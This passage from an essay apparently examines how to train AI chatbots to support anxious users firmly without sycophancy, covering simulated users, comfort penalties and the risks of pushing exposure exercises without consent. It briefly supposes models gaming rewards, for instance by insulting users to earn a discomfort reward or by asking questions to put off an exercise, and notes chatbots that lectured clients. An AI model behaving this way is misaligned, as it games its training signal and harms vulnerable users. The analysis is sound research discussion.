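However, the examples might not carry over to therapy. Learning to tell someone that muscle doesn't turn into fat may not help a model respond to a client who has said nothing false. Developers would need examples of the behaviour they want, such as staying warm while declining to reassure someone for the fifth time. They would also have to stop rewarding the opposite behaviour, since adding safety data did little to improve Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot while it was still learning from user feedback.

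Clinicians can help decide what good examples look like. OpenAI made clinician-guided changes to ChatGPT in October 2025, which may be why that month's version of GPT-5 did better in the long-conversation test that Morrin describes. But a model could become safer in a crisis without getting any better at supporting someone through a frightening exercise.

### Simulated users who are upset now and better later

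The nearest thing to exposure practice for a model would be training with simulated users who dislike a firm reply at first but benefit from it later. The user would beg for reassurance, get annoyed when the model withheld it, do the exercise anyway, and rate the conversation simulated weeks later. If only that later rating counted, the model could learn that a user's displeasure doesn't always mean a reply has failed.

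The two closest experiments each leave out part of this. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers gave ratings in hindsight, but without first going through anything unpleasant. TherapyGym simulated patients who were reluctant to change, but its reward didn't depend on any later recovery.

The model would practise much the same thing as therapists do, but the practice would work differently. Kemp and colleagues' virtual patient gives therapists a chance to find out that they and the patient can cope. A model may have no fear to overcome, so the practice would change it only through the reward.

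Both kinds of practice depend on how designers build the simulated patients or users. Kemp and colleagues' program lowered the virtual patient's distress by about one point every two minutes during exposure, whoever the therapist was. That is a reasonable way to show therapists what usually happens, but if every simulated user recovered after a firm push, a model would learn to push everyone. Some simulated users should therefore have a different problem, or never have agreed to the exercise, and they should end up worse off when the model insists.

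### When a model pushes too hard

Therapists could overcorrect too, but the research on training provides little evidence about this. None of the 15 studies that Trivasse and colleagues pooled listed possible adverse events, so they can't show whether any therapists became too confident and pushed clients too hard.

Penalising comfort could easily make a model harsh. If the comforting examples used to build a detector are warm and the challenging ones blunt, the detector may learn to recognise warmth. The penalty would then discourage the warm but firm replies that developers want. Steering Claude away from certain emotion vectors similarly made it less sycophantic but harsher. Some of the models that peer counsellors tested already lectured their clients, and a penalty on comfort could make that worse.

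Penalizing agreement can also make a model contradict users who are right, so Shapira and colleagues apply their penalty only when the user is mistaken. Suppose a user is right, the base policy agrees in 90% of its replies, and agreeing and disagreeing replies receive the same reward. If a developer mistakenly applied a penalty of 0.5 to agreement, training at β = 2 would raise the share of replies that wrongly disagree from 10% to 23%.

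The most serious mistake would be to push someone into exposure without an assessment or their consent. The client in the panic example has seen a doctor, and she and her therapist chose the exercise together. Another user might describe the same racing heart but never have had it checked. Soothing the client delays her progress, but telling the other user to run up the stairs could kill her if she has a heart condition.

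Consent matters even when the exercise is medically safe. Someone who has chosen to face a feared sensation can learn that she can cope with it. If a chatbot has pressured her into it, she may learn only to avoid the chatbot. She also needs to be able to stop, because a chatbot receives only what she types and can't see that she is about to faint, as a therapist in the room could.

### Discomfort that serves the user's goal

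A comfort detector can't tell these users apart, because the right reply depends on facts that may not appear in the reply itself. "I'm here with you. Let's breathe slowly together for a minute" may be drift if the client is about to start her exercise, and kindness if she has just come home from her father's funeral. If she has a new kind of chest pain, the same reply is dangerous, because she needs urgent medical help.

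Rewarding discomfort wouldn't solve the problem either, because not every unpleasant step helps the user. A model rewarded whenever users felt worse could earn that reward by insulting them.

To apply Shapira and colleagues' penalty, someone has to know whether the user's belief is false. To penalize avoidance, they would have to know whether comfort gets in the way of something the user wants. In the panic example, the client wants to take the stairs again, has chosen an exercise that is likely to help, and has no new medical reason to stop, so a reply that drops the exercise works against her goal. If she decides, when she is calm, that she no longer wants this treatment, the same reply respects her decision.

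A therapist usually knows the client's goals and circumstances, whereas a chatbot may have only one frightened message. It could ask whether this feels like her usual attacks and whether she still wants to do the exercise she planned. Developers could reward the model for asking such questions when the answers would change its advice. But they would have to check what it did next, because it could also learn to put off the exercise by asking more questions.
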